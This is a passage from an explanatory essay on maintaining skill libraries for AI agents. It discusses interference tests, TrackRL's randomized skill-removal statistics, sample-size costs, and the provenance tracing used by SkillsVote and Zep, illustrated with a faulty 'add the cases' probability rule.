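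Ordinary tasks hid most of these problems. With vague triggers, the agent loaded 3.7 times as much skill text, but its accuracy fell by only about three points. When two skills claimed the same operations, the wrong one handled just 3 of 32 ordinary tasks, although the agent reported a conflict in nearly every direct check. Kang argues that a task can reveal a flaw only if the flaw can make that task fail. The test set therefore included requests that fall just outside a skill's purpose, could fit two skills, or need no skill.

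The same approach can expose a procedure that gives right answers for the wrong reasons. "Add the cases" passes any test made of questions about separate events, but fails on the two-dice question, where the double 5 belongs to both cases. Someone has to think of that overlap before they can test for it, and for most procedures in a large library, nobody has written down the condition that such a question should test.

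An interference test can show that a new entry for independent events is being used in place of the general rule for overlapping events. It won't detect a false formula that has no competing entry in the library, such as the one for the mixtilinear circle. An owner also can't test every pair in a large library, but could test the pairs with the most similar triggers.

### Removing procedures on evidence

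A procedure's record of successes can mislead, because agents may choose it mainly for easy tasks. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TrackRL that avoids this problem by withholding skills at random. The system trains a small model by reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each task. Whenever it retrieves a skill, it randomly decides for most attempts whether to include the skill in the prompt.

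If three of four attempts succeed with a skill and two of four succeed without it, the skill's gain for that group of eight is 25 percentage points. Task difficulty can't explain the difference because all eight attempts are at the same task. The system decides separately whether to include each skill, so a useless skill is less likely to be credited with the effect of a useful one retrieved alongside it. It averages the gains across groups, giving more weight to groups that are larger, more evenly split, or more recent.

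The system uses these estimates to decide what to do with each skill:

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Leave it on trial | It has fewer than 10 comparisons |
| Remove it as harmful | Its average effect is negative even after adding two standard errors, an allowance for chance |
| Retire it | It has no positive effect, and the model reliably succeeds without it (only for skills that guide a whole task) |
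| Drop it to save space | It has no positive effect, and its part of the library holds more than 300 skills |
| Keep it | None of the above applies |

On household tasks in familiar rooms, the trained model succeeded 78.1% of the time with its library, compared with 71.9% when the system never removed skills. Without the library, the success rates were 72.7% and 53.1%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model keeps depending on its old skills if they are always available.

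The system logs each decision with the statistics behind it, so an outsider can later work out why it kept or removed a skill. It also rejects any new skill whose description closely matches that of a skill it removed as harmful. This would stop some attempts to bring back a deleted rule, but a reworded version could get through.

Zhu and colleagues warn that a harmful skill stays in the library until enough comparisons accumulate. They recommend that anyone using the system outside simulations first add checks that work without waiting for statistics.

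The wait can be long. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks without a procedure and 60% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, the owner needs:

runs in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² = 7.84 × 0.45 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 353

In this formula, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. So the test takes about 350 runs with the procedure and 350 without. At 5,000 tokens a run and $10 per million tokens, those 700 runs cost $35, more than three times the cost of the ten-minute human review in the earlier examples. An owner who experiments on real work avoids most of that cost because the runs would happen anyway, but the procedure then causes about 35 extra failures before the test ends.

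Larger drops take far fewer runs to detect. A fall from 70% to 40% takes about 40 in each group, while a fall from 70% to 65% takes nearly 1,400. TrackRL's minimum of ten comparisons covers about 80 attempts, half of them with the skill. If those attempts were independent, the system would flag a ten-point drop as harmful at that stage only about one time in seven.

Many procedures will always have too few uses for a reliable test. In the earlier example of a library with 1,000 procedures and 100,000 uses, the 990 less popular procedures averaged about 50 uses each. Testing them all also produces false alarms. If none of the 1,000 had any effect, a 5% test would mark about 25 as harmful and 25 as helpful.

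A faulty rule can raise a model's success rate, even when success is measured perfectly. Suppose a model without the rule answers 90% of probability questions correctly. With the rule "add the cases", it gets every question about separate events right and every question about overlapping events wrong. If 5% of the questions involve overlap, the rule raises its accuracy to 95%. TrackRL would keep the rule, and the log would contain good evidence for keeping it. An owner would find the fault only by measuring the two kinds of question separately.

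### Tracing where a procedure came from

Some errors will pass every check, so an owner also needs to know which other procedures a faulty one has affected. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits which parts of a run can change the library. The system splits the run into subtasks, each with one objective, one source of evidence about the result, and at most one skill. For each subtask, it records whether the outcome was caused by the skill, the agent's own exploration, the surrounding software, or the way the result was judged.

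The system changes its skills only when an agent discovers something reusable during a successful subtask. It combines discoveries that support the same lesson, then edits the relevant skill, creates a new one, or does nothing. It records failures only for diagnosis, which should prevent a broken test or missing file from causing an edit to a sound skill. However, this relies on identifying causes correctly, and Zhao and colleagues found that in other systems, a quarter to a half of updates were based on a wrong or invented cause.

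When the library grew during testing, SkillsVote raised overall scores by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points across two sets of programming tasks and three models. On the hardest command-line tasks, however, GPT-5.2's score fell from 40.7% to 34.0%. A fixed library of 10,000 selected public skills lowered GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tasks by ten points.

Zep, which sells memory systems for AI agents, keeps more detailed records. Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe Zep's Agent Skills service in *Learning by Doing*. They work for Zep, so this is the company's account of its own product.

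The service records each attempt at a task, its outcome, and who or what confirmed that outcome. An agent's own report of success isn't enough to support a new skill. One model drafts the skill and cites the recorded events behind each claim, a second model checks the claims, and ordinary software confirms that the cited events exist. By default, a skill that passes these checks enters the library without human approval.

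A skill can start with a provisional status after one confirmed success, because some procedures are needed so rarely that a second may take a long time to arrive. The service also gives each skill a trust value, a cautious estimate of its success rate that stays low until the skill has many confirmed uses. It is about 21% after one success in one use, 72% after ten in ten, and 83% after 90 in 100. Chalef and colleagues point out that the trust value doesn't show whether the skill caused the successes, which would take a controlled comparison.

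Each change to a procedure creates a new version, and developers can restore earlier ones. The service also links each recorded use to the version the agent had, so the trace still identifies the right instructions if the procedure later changes.

In Zep's tests, a strong model solved tasks first, and three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without the resulting skills. The skills raised pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 points. The main tests didn't measure performance on new kinds of task or how well the records help people find and remove errors.

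If someone deletes a trace, every skill that cites it becomes unavailable at once, and the service schedules a repair. Withdrawing a faulty skill requires a longer search:

1. Find every trace in which an agent used the faulty skill.
2. Find every skill that cites one of those traces.
3. Repeat both steps for each skill found.

Without records linking "add the cases" to the skills derived from it, the owner would have to reread the library or wait for the same errors to return. A system that discards its guidance after use would still need the first step, because it keeps its traces.

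The search will also turn up sound procedures, since an agent can load a skill without being influenced by it, so it makes sense to suspend and retest them before deleting any. The search can miss copies in other libraries, and it can't undo any training on the traces.

Records like these help limit the damage from an error after someone has found it, but they rarely reveal the error. A citation shows that a step occurred in a successful run, not that the step was valid. The faulty dice rule could cite a real run in which the agent added 1/36 and 1/36 and correctly answered 2/36. A checker that compared the rule with that run would find every step in the record, even though the rule is wrong.
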